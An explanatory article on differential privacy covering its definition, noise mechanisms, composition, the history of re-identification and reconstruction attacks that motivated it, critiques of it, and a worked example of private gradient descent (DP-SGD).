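# Differential privacy as a worst-case definition in machine learning, and how it compares with worst-case ideas in AI alignment

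## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. An algorithm satisfies it if the probabilities of its possible outputs hardly change when one person's data is added to or removed from the dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 as "indistinguishability", and *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) restated it in its current terms. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google, Apple and Microsoft have since adopted it. The US Census Bureau also used it to publish results of the 2020 census.

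The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that the definition describes algorithms, not datasets. To tell whether a published table is differentially private, one has to examine the procedure that produced it, not just the table itself.

### Average performance and the worst case

Machine learning researchers mostly judge their methods by average performance. They train a model on one part of their data, test it on a part they held back (the test set), and report its accuracy, the share of correct answers. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes accuracy as the field's default performance metric. A model with 99% accuracy gets one test example in a hundred wrong, but the figure does not show which examples those are, or how much worse the model would do if someone chose the inputs to make it fail.

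Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every input and every attacker that a threat model allows, including unexpected inputs. A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, sees and can do, and what counts as a successful attack. Without one, "every attacker" has no definite meaning and could include someone who steals the whole database, which would defeat any scheme for publishing statistics safely.

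Averages measure privacy badly because a low average can hide the total exposure of a few people. Dwork and colleagues imagine an algorithm that publishes each record in a database in full with some small probability. If that probability is one in a million and the database holds a million people, the algorithm exposes one person per run on average. Yet adding or removing one person shifts the distribution of outputs by only one part in a million in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. By this measure, the algorithm is almost perfectly private. They reject this as a "lottery" at the expense of the unlucky few. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) makes a similar point about mutual information, which measures how much an output reveals on average. Capping that average still allows rare disclosures of unlimited size.

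### The definition

An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is any procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result, such as a number, a table or the weights of a neural network. Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit of data. For now, a unit is one person's record, so D might be a survey and D′ the same survey without one respondent. S is a set of outputs of interest, such as "all counts above 520". The probabilities come only from random choices inside M, while D and D′ stay fixed. The definition therefore assumes nothing about which datasets are likely, which is why *Differential privacy* (Dwork, 2022) calls it a worst-case notion.

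The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. When δ is zero, the larger can be at most about 1.1 times the smaller at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 148 times at ε = 5. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, which gives perfect privacy but makes the output useless.

M has to be random. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example. An agency publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data. The true count is 523 with the record of a woman named Jessie and 522 without it. What 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has counted the other 522 learns Jessie's age, while someone with no other information learns almost nothing. Differential privacy avoids having to guess what readers know. If the agency adds random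 noise, it can publish 523 whether or not Jessie's record is in the data, and it only has to control how much more likely 523 is in one case than in the other.

Most of the guarantee's strength comes from the words "every pair" and "every set". Any attack, from a quick guess to a year's work on a supercomputer, sorts the possible outputs into those from which the attacker concludes that Jessie is in the data and those from which the attacker does not. The outputs that lead to "yes" form a set S, and the inequality already covers that set, so computing power makes no difference. Side knowledge makes no difference either, because the inequality holds for each pair of neighbours separately. It holds even against an attacker who has both D and D′ in full and only needs to work out which one the algorithm used. The attacker may also read M's source code. Kifer and colleagues consider this openness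 an advantage, since statisticians who know how the noise was generated can correct for it. Older methods, which depended on keeping the details secret, made that impossible.

The guarantee covers only the output of M. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that differential privacy gives no protection if intruders break into the server that holds the raw records. The guarantee also depends on the code doing what the proof assumes. A bug that halves the noise on a count doubles the true ε, and the published figures may not reveal it.

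The unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one unit of data, also has to be right. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* distinguishes versions that protect a single event, such as one visit to a web page, from versions that protect everything one user contributed. Two companies can therefore quote the same ε and offer very different protection. A smaller choice is how neighbouring datasets may differ. Karmitsa and colleagues list three options: one dataset has an extra record, a different record in the same place, or a blank where the record was. Dwork notes that the choice between adding a record and replacing one rarely matters beyond a factor of two in ε. With replacement, though, both datasets have the same size, so an agency may publish the exact number of records without noise.

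The parameter δ (delta) is a small additive allowance by which the ε bound may fail. It caps the probability of a catastrophic output, one that could never have appeared without a certain person's record and so proves that the record was there. Kifer and colleagues show that δ is not, as people often assume, the probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε. Even a small δ can permit a serious privacy breach. Dwork describes an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

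For this reason, δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, prove that the guarantee stays meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n. For a million people and ε = 0.5, this bound is one in four million. According to Kifer and colleagues, most algorithms in practical use have no catastrophic outputs. The calculations below set δ to zero, which is called pure differential privacy.

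### Noise for a count

The Laplace mechanism, which comes from the 2006 paper, is the standard way to publish a number with differential privacy. It starts from sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change the quantity in question. One person more or less changes a count by at most 1, so a count has sensitivity 1. The mechanism computes the true count and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away exponentially on both sides. Its height at the value y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b). The scale b sets the width of the curve, and the rule for choosing it is

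b = sensitivity / ε.

For a count and ε = 0.5, the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

A short proof shows that this works. If the true counts are 523 and 522, the distances from any published number to the two counts differ by at most 1. The heights of the two curves at that number therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(1/2) (about 1.65), which equals e^ε for ε = 0.5.

The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and 95% of published figures fall within 6 of the true count. The amount of noise is the same for a database of any size, so it has little effect on large counts. An error of 6 is about 1% of a count of 523, but it makes a count of 8 nearly worthless. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* treats this heavier effect on small groups as a hazard.

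Sensitivity is itself a worst-case quantity, because it is a maximum over all possible datasets, not just the one at hand. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, since one person's income has no upper limit. Analysts therefore clamp the data by lowering every income above a chosen limit to that limit before adding. If incomes then range from zero to $100,000, the sensitivity is $100,000, and the noise scale at ε = 0.5 is $200,000. The median is harder to handle, because one extra person barely changes it on many datasets but changes it a lot on others. Fitting the noise to the actual dataset is not enough for differential privacy, because the amount of noise would then depend on the records it is meant to hide.

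### What ε means for one person

One way to interpret ε is as a limit on how much the output can change an attacker's beliefs. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Ted, considers the strongest attacker, who knows every record except the target's and only has to decide whether the target is in the data. The output can multiply or divide the attacker's odds that the target is present by at most e^ε. Suppose the attacker starts with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the output can raise that probability to at most about 2.7%, or lower it to no less than about 0.4%. Larger values of ε give much weaker protection. At ε = 5, Ted calculates, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%.

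These figures are upper bounds. Dwork notes that for ε up to 1, the average privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) is at most ε². At ε = 0.1, the privacy loss is never more than 0.1, and its average is at most 0.01.

The other common interpretation treats the attack as a statistical test that uses an output to decide whether a given record was in the data. This is called membership inference. If the test raises a false alarm about an absent record with probability α, it detects a present record with probability at most e^ε · α. At ε = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%, so the attacker misses more than nine in ten of the records that were present.

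Kasiviswanathan and Smith warn that this interpretation can mislead when stated loosely. Consider an algorithm that picks one person out of n at random and prints that person's record. For any given person, a test's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most 1/n. It is therefore true that every test gives nearly the same verdict whether or not the person's record was there, yet the algorithm reveals someone's record every time. Differential privacy excludes this algorithm because it bounds the ratio of the two rates. Under pure differential privacy, a test that never raises a false alarm can never detect anyone.

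Both interpretations concern the effect of taking part, but a publication can harm people in other ways. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom the attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking and lung disease go together, so the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, and an insurer might raise her premium. The study would have supported the same conclusion without her data. The guarantee bounds extra harm relative to a reference situation, or comparator, which is the same analysis run without Alice's data rather than a world without the study. Kasiviswanathan and Smith explain that no useful study could meet the stricter standard of comparison with a world without the study if attackers may have arbitrary side knowledge, because a useful study teaches people something about the population.

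Differential privacy also promises only a degree of protection. It bounds a change in probabilities, so it does not support absolute claims such as the one in NIST's example, where a software vendor guarantees that re-identifying a person in the database will be impossible. How much protection the bound gives depends on ε, and what counts as a small ε in practice is disputed.

*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) objects to the attacker assumed in these calculations, who has compromised every record but one. The paper argues that such an attacker is extremely improbable, that a real intruder would hold some fraction of the data or all of it, and that nothing can protect privacy once all of it has been taken. The paper also considers the loss of accuracy very high, with some reason. Cyffers compares results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where the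 best ordinary models reach around 90% and a fully differentially private one reached 39.2% at ε = 8.

The objection that the attacker is improbable is weaker, because the definition doesn't assume that such an attacker exists. Its bounds also hold for anyone who knows less, so they cover more ordinary attackers without anyone having to list them. A measure built around a more realistic attacker can allow better accuracy, but it relies on correct assumptions about what attackers know now and will know later. The paper's alternative, which tailors the measure to specific sensitive information, neither implies differential privacy nor follows from it.

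### Reusing, repeating and duplicating data

Once a differentially private result is released, nothing anyone does with it can raise ε unless they go back to the raw data. This is called the post-processing property. Suppose an agency obtains a noisy count of 519.3 at ε = 0.5, rounds it to 519 and divides by a publicly known population of 10,000 to get 5.19%. The percentage still has ε = 0.5. The same holds if a stranger combines the figure with another database ten years later, which is why Dwork calls the definition "future-proof". Using a trained machine learning model is also post-processing, so if the training was differentially private, the model can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. Cyffers contrasts this guarantee with measures based only on known attacks, which are unlikely to stay valid as the field develops.

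Using the data again adds to the privacy loss, and the composition rule gives the total. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with some patients in common. If each publishes statistics at ε = 0.5, a patient of both has a total ε of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The losses add because the two sets of noise are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1. The sum is still valid if one hospital chooses its questions after seeing what the other published.

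A privacy definition needs such a rule because analysts can repeat queries. An analyst who asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers reduces the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.28, which is enough to tell 523 from 522 with fair confidence. By composition, the total ε is 100 × 0.5 = 50, and e^50 is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. To prevent this, a curator sets a privacy budget, a total ε fixed in advance, and stops answering once it is used up.

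Adding up the ε values is safe but often overstates the privacy loss. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that reports twice, with independent noise, whether Jessie has cancer. At ε = 0.5, each report is true with probability 62%. The two reports contradict each other 47% of the time, in which case they cancel out and leave an attacker's odds unchanged. Such cancellation matters a great deal over thousands of computations on the same data, as in model training, and tighter privacy accounting methods make use of it.

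Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. If a dataset contains k copies of a person's record, removing that person means removing k records, and each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. The person's effective ε is therefore k times the stated one. With three copies at ε = 0.5, the effective ε is 1.5, and the possible factor rises from 1.65 to about 4.5. The same arithmetic applies to a household of three that wants to hide a fact about all its members. A badly chosen unit of privacy weakens the guarantee in the same way. If a dataset protects single posts at ε = 0.5, someone with 40 posts has a guarantee of only ε = 20.

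### Who adds the noise

In the examples of the agency and the hospitals, one party holds all the true records and adds noise before publishing. This is the central model, and it needs a trusted curator who will not misuse the records and whose server is secure. NIST observes that people often want differential privacy because they don't trust the data collector. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the collector never sees the true values, and a thief who breaks into the server finds only noisy ones.

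Randomised response, the classic local method, dates from 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. Ted describes a version for a survey on illegal drugs. Each participant flips a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Researchers can still get a usable estimate of drug use. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of the answers were random, and about 250 of those were yes. That leaves about 150 yes answers among about 500 truthful ones, or 30%.

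The local model requires less trust than the central model but is less accurate, because every answer carries noise. The error of a local count grows with the square root of the number of people, while the error of a central count stays the same. For 10,000 people and ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the error is 2.8 with the Laplace mechanism and about 198 with randomised response. Local collection therefore suits only strong signals. Apple uses it to estimate how popular emojis are, and NIST notes that the results are useful only for the most popular ones. One compromise is the shuffling model, in which people add a little noise themselves and a partly trusted intermediary mixes their reports before passing them on. This takes less noise than the local model and more than the central one.

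## Why the definition took this form

Differential privacy is a condition on an algorithm. It requires noise, and it compares a release only with what the algorithm would release without one person's data. Computer scientists settled on these choices after a decade of failed attempts to anonymize data and two theorems on the limits of the privacy that any useful release can offer.

### Records without names

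For a long time, organisations that published records about people usually deleted the names and addresses first. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) call this pseudonymisation in *Anonymization*, and note that practitioners often mistook it for full anonymity. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees released hospital records with the names and addresses removed, but with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex still included.

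As a graduate student, Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, as she describes in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). The list gave names along with ZIP code, sex and birth date, which the hospital records also contained. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. According to Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002), six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. This was enough to pick out his hospital record, although the match was strong evidence rather than proof, because the list omitted residents who had not registered to vote. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes Sweeney's estimate that the same three details probably single out 87% of the US population.

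In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. AOL would not have listed search text alongside birth dates as identifying information, but Arnold's searches were enough to identify her.

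Two months later the film rental company Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix told subscribers that they probably couldn't find even their own records, because the data were only a sample and the company had altered some of them. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this was wrong. Its algorithm starts from a few things an attacker might know about someone's viewing and scores every record by how well it fits them. Agreement on a rarely rated film adds more to the score than agreement on a popular one. The algorithm reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

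An attacker could single out 99% of the records by knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without dates, an attacker who knew eight films outside the 500 most rated, and was right about six, could still identify 84%. The alterations to the data gave little protection, since Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in it and at most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one of them and 5 of 229 for the other.

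They also compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a film website. Two users matched Netflix records that were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, while for nearly all the others the gap was at most 2. One match exposed a man's ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that he had not rated publicly. The sample was too small to show how many IMDb users an attacker could identify, and Narayanan and Shmatikov present it only as a proof of concept. They answered readers who thought film ratings too trivial to protect by writing that what matters is whether the release could harm any subscriber, not whether the average subscriber cares.

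### Why k-anonymity did not help

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The publisher first decides which columns an attacker might already know, such as age, sex and ZIP code, which are called quasi-identifiers. The publisher then coarsens or deletes values until every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, at least five records, including Weld's, would have matched his entry in the voter list equally well.

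This fails if all five patients have the same diagnosis, since the attacker then doesn't need to know which record is Weld's. The protection also depends on which columns are treated as quasi-identifiers, and Gadotti and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows one extra fact can undo it. No sensible choice of columns existed for the Netflix data, because a colleague might mention any film at lunch. Treating every column as a quasi-identifier would have made the data useless. Gadotti and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis which found that even k = 2 badly damages a table with 10 to 15 quasi-identifiers, and the Netflix data had thousands of columns.

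Several releases together can undo k-anonymity's protection even if each satisfies it. Suppose Jessie is a patient at two hospitals, and each publishes a table with k = 3. The three records that fit her show cancer, asthma and flu at one hospital, and cancer, diabetes and a broken leg at the other. Only cancer appears in both, so the two tables together reveal her diagnosis. The guide *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* notes that such composition attacks also defeat l-diversity and t-closeness, later repairs that add conditions on the sensitive column.

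The common weakness is that k-anonymity is a property of the finished table, which is why Dwork and colleagues call it "syntactic". Someone can check it by looking at the table alone, but what a table reveals also depends on other data and on how the publisher made it. If the publisher coarsens values only where it has to, a reader who knows this can work backwards from the coarsening to the original values. Gadotti and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that worked on a real dataset even though the publisher had treated every column as a quasi-identifier. A composition rule like the one for ε needs a limit on how strongly the output depends on each person, which is a property of the algorithm.

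### Reconstructing a database from its statistics

Exact totals can reveal personal information, even though they have no rows to match with a voter list. Suppose 41 employees who joined before 1 May have diabetes, and 42 who joined before 2 May do. If only one person joined on 1 May, anyone who knows who that was can tell that the person has diabetes. The natural defence is to make each total slightly wrong, but in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors are not enough to protect privacy.

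An attacker can work out private information from published counts even when the counts contain errors. For example, a firm has four employees, Anna, Bob, Carol and Dave. Only Anna and Bob have diabetes, and the attacker wants to find out who does. The firm publishes four counts of employees with diabetes, each wrong by at most 1, and the attacker knows this limit.

| Group | True count | Published count | Counts the attacker considers possible |
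|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff (Anna, Bob, Carol) | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Over 40 (Anna, Bob, Dave) | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Warehouse (Carol, Dave) | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Drive to work (Anna, Carol, Dave) | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Suppose Anna did not have diabetes. Then Bob and Carol would both need to have it to bring the full-time count up to 2, and Dave would need to have it to bring the over-40 count up to 2. But then two people in the warehouse would have diabetes, and at most one does. So Anna has diabetes, and the same argument applies to Bob. At most one of the drivers can have it, and Anna does, so Carol and Dave don't. The attacker has recovered all four diagnoses, although three of the four published figures are wrong. With other errors, several answers might have remained possible, and the attacker would have needed more counts.

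*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the general result. A database holds one secret bit (yes or no) for each of n people, and the attacker knows everything else about them. The attacker asks how many people in a group have a "yes", defining the group by known characteristics, as in the example, and never by name. If the attacker can ask about every possible group, and each answer is wrong by at most E, then the attacker can recover all but at most 4E of the bits. For 100 people and answers wrong by up to 5, the attacker can recover at least 80 of the bits correctly.

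The attacker chooses any list of bits that fits all the published answers within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. Suppose a list differs from the truth for more than 4E people. Then it must make more than 2E mistakes in one direction, for example by showing "no" for more than 2E people whose true bit is "yes". The attacker asked about every group, including the group made up of these people. The true count for that group and the list's count differ by more than 2E, so they can't both be within E of the published answer. Such a list therefore doesn't fit, so any list the attacker chooses is wrong for at most 4E people.

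This attack needs 2ⁿ queries, which is infeasible even for 100 people. Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical because it needs only about as many queries as there are people, each about a random group. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, then rounds each to 0 or 1. The number of wrong bits is at most roughly a constant times E², so the attack succeeds when E is well below the square root of n. For 10,000 people, that threshold is around 100, or 1% of the database. Later work showed that the attack still succeeds if only three quarters of the answers are this accurate.

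A publisher who wants to answer many varied questions about the same people must therefore accept errors of roughly this size, whatever method is used. The alternatives are to answer fewer questions or only less demanding ones, such as a single histogram. In Dwork's informal version, known as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, "overly accurate" estimates of "too many" statistics completely destroy privacy. The US Census Bureau later took the threat seriously enough to try a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 data.

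Resistance to reconstruction would still be a poor definition of privacy. Cohen and colleagues imagine a publisher who picks half the people at random and computes every statistic from their data alone. No attacker can reliably recover three quarters of the bits, because the output doesn't depend on the other half's data. But the output can reveal everything about the people who were picked. Dinur and Nissim had shown how much accuracy makes reconstruction possible, but researchers still needed a definition of privacy.

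### A goal that no useful release can meet

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. This goal resembles the standard for encryption, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing about a message's contents by intercepting it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal. Cynthia Dwork had already published a version of the result in 2006.

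In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little from this alone, but can work out her height by combining it with the published average. The attack works even if Gross is not Lithuanian and not in the database, so deleting her record would not prevent it.

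The proof turns this into a method that works for almost any secret and any useful release. A release is useful only if people learn something from it that they could not predict. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, and the published average will end in a digit that nobody can guess, which turns out to be 4. Someone who knows both digits adds them, drops the tens and gives the attacker the result, 1. The 1 alone reveals nothing, because it fits every possible secret equally well. Once the average is published, the attacker can decode the 1 by subtracting 4 and adding 10, which gives 7. Adding noise to the release doesn't make Dalenius's goal achievable, because the full proof uses a coding method that tolerates errors. The attack also needs little computing power.

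Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since someone with access to the database has to prepare the hint. They conclude that nobody can publish anything useful and also guarantee that no one will be exposed, if attackers may have arbitrary side knowledge. This doesn't mean that every release will expose someone. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a public database, the honest analyst and the attacker may be the same person, using the same published information.

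### Promising less

According to Dwork's 2006 paper, this result motivated differential privacy. Gross can suffer harm whether or not she is in the database, so its owner can't promise her safety, only that her own record will make little difference. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced the absolute guarantee with a relative one, which compares the analysis with the same analysis run without her data. Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which replaced "indistinguishability" and first appeared in Dwork's paper.

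Dwork and colleagues trace parts of the idea to earlier work. Researchers had measured privacy by the amount of noise added to a value, and in 2003 Evfimievski and colleagues objected that this average measure allows rare but serious breaches. They proposed limiting the worst-case change in an attacker's beliefs instead. The 2006 definition extends their measure from people who randomise their own answers to any algorithm that runs on a database.

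The definition also departs from cryptography, where designers make leakage small enough to ignore, because a statistical database with so little leakage would be useless. Suppose two databases of 1,000 people each have nobody in common. Replacing one record at a time turns one database into the other. Each replacement changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so all 1,000 together change it by a factor of at most e^(1000ε). At ε = 0.00001, that is a change of at most about 1%, so the output would be nearly the same for every database of this size and would reveal almost nothing about the data. Useful answers from a database of n people need an ε of at least about 1/n. With leakage this large, a limit on the difference between probabilities would allow the "lottery" that publishes a few people's records in full, so the definition limits the ratio of the probabilities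 instead.

By design, this comparator leaves Alice, the smoker in the lung disease example, exposed to whatever the study finds about smokers. It limits only the extra risk from taking part. If her premium would go up with probability 10% without her data, then at ε = 0.1 it would go up with probability at most about 11% with her data. Dwork and colleagues credit McSherry and Kunal Talwar with a general version of this argument, which shows that taking part changes a person's expected benefit by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever non-negative values are assigned to the possible outcomes. Alice therefore also gains little by lying to the researchers.

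The formula that protects Alice still lets researchers learn about smokers as a group. The bound weakens as the group grows, and at ε = 0.1 the factor for a thousand people is e^100, which is effectively no limit. Dwork and Naor intended this, since the purpose of a study is to disclose facts about large groups. The people who commission a study must decide separately whether it should go ahead if it may raise smokers' premiums. Dwork notes that comparing the output with and without a person's record still makes sense for a census, even though nobody may legally opt out.

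### Correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, argue that this promise is weaker than it sounds when records are correlated. After Jessie's record is deleted, other people's records can still contain evidence about her. Suppose she lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A health agency publishes the number of cases at her address with ε = 0.5. The true count is 10 or 0, and noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 rarely hides the difference. A published count of 10 is e^5, or about 148, times as likely if the household is ill as if it is well. An attacker who first thought both equally likely would now be more than 99% sure that Jessie is ill. Readers who remember only that ε is 0.5 may expect her odds to shift by a factor of 1.65 at most.

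The reply is that the definition compares releases with and without Jessie's record. Without it, the true count would have been 9 or 0, and the published 10 would have favoured illness by a factor of e^4.5, or 90. The attacker would still have been almost 99% sure. Her record raised the factor from 90 to 148, a ratio of 1.65, which is the most the definition allows. Joining the dataset therefore did her little harm, though the release as a whole harmed her a great deal. Dwork and colleagues accept the underlying point, citing Kifer and Machanavajjhala for the fact that a guarantee about an attacker's beliefs before and after a release needs assumptions about what the attacker believed beforehand. Comparing releases with and without one person's data requires no such assumptions.

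The objection therefore refutes a careless reading of the definition but not the theorem. It still matters in practice, because a dataset with one person removed may be the wrong comparison for data on infections, genomes or social networks. An agency can make the whole household the unit of privacy, which for ten people requires ten times as much noise on this count. The blog post *How To Deal with Database Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) lists other definitions, such as dependent differential privacy, in which the amount of noise depends on an estimate of the correlation in the dataset. These again require advance knowledge of how the data are related, and a wrong estimate weakens the protection.

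### Unrealistic attackers and ruined data

In *Fool's Gold* (2013), Jane Bambauer, Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Rathindra Sarathy argue that differential privacy guards against attackers who do not exist, and that the noise this requires ruins the data. They add that if an agency raises ε until its figures are usable again, little protection is left.

Suppose an agency publishes the average income in a village of 50 people at ε = 0.5 and caps incomes at $100,000. The noise added to the average has a standard deviation of about $5,700. If the agency raises the cap to $10 million to count the richest residents' incomes in full, the standard deviation rises to about $566,000, which makes the published average useless. The agency has to add this much noise even if no resident earns more than $50,000.

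Others share their doubts about the attackers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* praises Sweeney's work but denies that it discredits removing identifying details in general. Gadotti and colleagues describe a long dispute between "formalists", who want definitions that hold in any setting, and "pragmatists", who would rather judge each release in its context and rely partly on contracts and access controls. The pragmatists have a good case when a few vetted researchers use the data in a secure room, because the agency knows who they are and can punish them for misuse.

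The case is much weaker for public releases. Netflix based its assurance to subscribers on a judgement about what attackers could plausibly do, and Narayanan and Shmatikov refuted that assurance within a year and a half. Netflix later withdrew the data but could not recall the copies. Gadotti and colleagues list other re-identifications since then, in health records from Washington state and Australia and in Donald Trump's tax data.

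The charge of ruined data holds for small groups and for quantities with extreme values, as in the village, but not for simple counts in large surveys. If half of a random sample of 10,000 people answer yes, random sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of 50, and Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 raises it only to about 50.1. Giving up differential privacy would not remove the tradeoff between accuracy and privacy, because Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to every method of answering many questions about the same people. The theorem does not show that every use of differential privacy adds only as much noise as necessary. Cohen and colleagues report that differentially private algorithms come close to the theoretical limit in some cases. In others, a better algorithm might recover some of the lost accuracy.

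## Private gradient descent

*How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains that, contrary to a common misconception, a machine learning model with good test accuracy does not necessarily preserve privacy. To guarantee privacy, the training itself has to be differentially private, and the difficulty is deciding where in the training to add noise.

### From finished models to training steps

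Training chooses a model's parameters, or weights, to make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model fits the training data. Kamalika Chaudhuri, Claire Monteleoni and Anand Sarwate gave two private versions of this procedure in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009). Output perturbation trains the model as usual and adds noise to the finished weights. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss and then finds the weights that minimise the altered loss.

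Output perturbation needs the sensitivity of the finished weights, which can be calculated when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). A penalty on large weights, with strength Λ, makes the bowl steeper, which limits how far one record among n can move its lowest point. If the data and the slope of the loss are scaled to at most 1, that limit is 2/(nΛ), or 0.02 for 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01. Objective perturbation adds noise that doesn't depend on this sensitivity, but the proof that it is private usually needs a convex loss too.

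The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many local minima, and one extra image might lead training to a different one. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explains that there is generally no useful limit on how far the final weights could move, and that adding enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead limited each example's influence at every step of training.

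Shuang Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate had already added noise to the steps for simpler models in 2013. In 2014 Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved that a noisy gradient method comes close to the best possible accuracy for convex losses. Both analyses assumed a known limit on the effect of any one example, which neural networks lack.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that shows how the loss changes as the weight increases. At each step, SGD averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance downhill. The private version, DP-SGD, takes N training examples, an expected batch size L, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate η. Each step runs as follows:

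1. Include each training example in the batch with probability q = L/N, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Divide each g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This clipping shortens long gradients to length C and leaves the others alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by L.
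5. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, currently 0.50 and 0.20, with C = 1, σ = 1, η = 0.1 and L = 3. The random draw picks three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Second | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Third | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.5, 0.4). If the sampled noise is (−0.6, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.9, 0.9), and dividing by 3 gives (0.3, 0.3). The new weights are 0.47 and 0.17. Ordinary SGD would have moved the weights to 0.27 and about −0.05, mostly because of the third example.

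Suppose the third example is Jessie's. Without it, the clipped sum would have been (0.9, −0.4), which is 1 away from (1.5, 0.4). No example can shift the sum by more than C, because step 3 shortens any gradient longer than C, just as clamping incomes before adding them up limits each person's effect on the total. This holds for every network, every setting of the weights and every image, even a mislabelled or malicious one. The sum is divided by the fixed number L because Jessie's presence could change the actual batch size.

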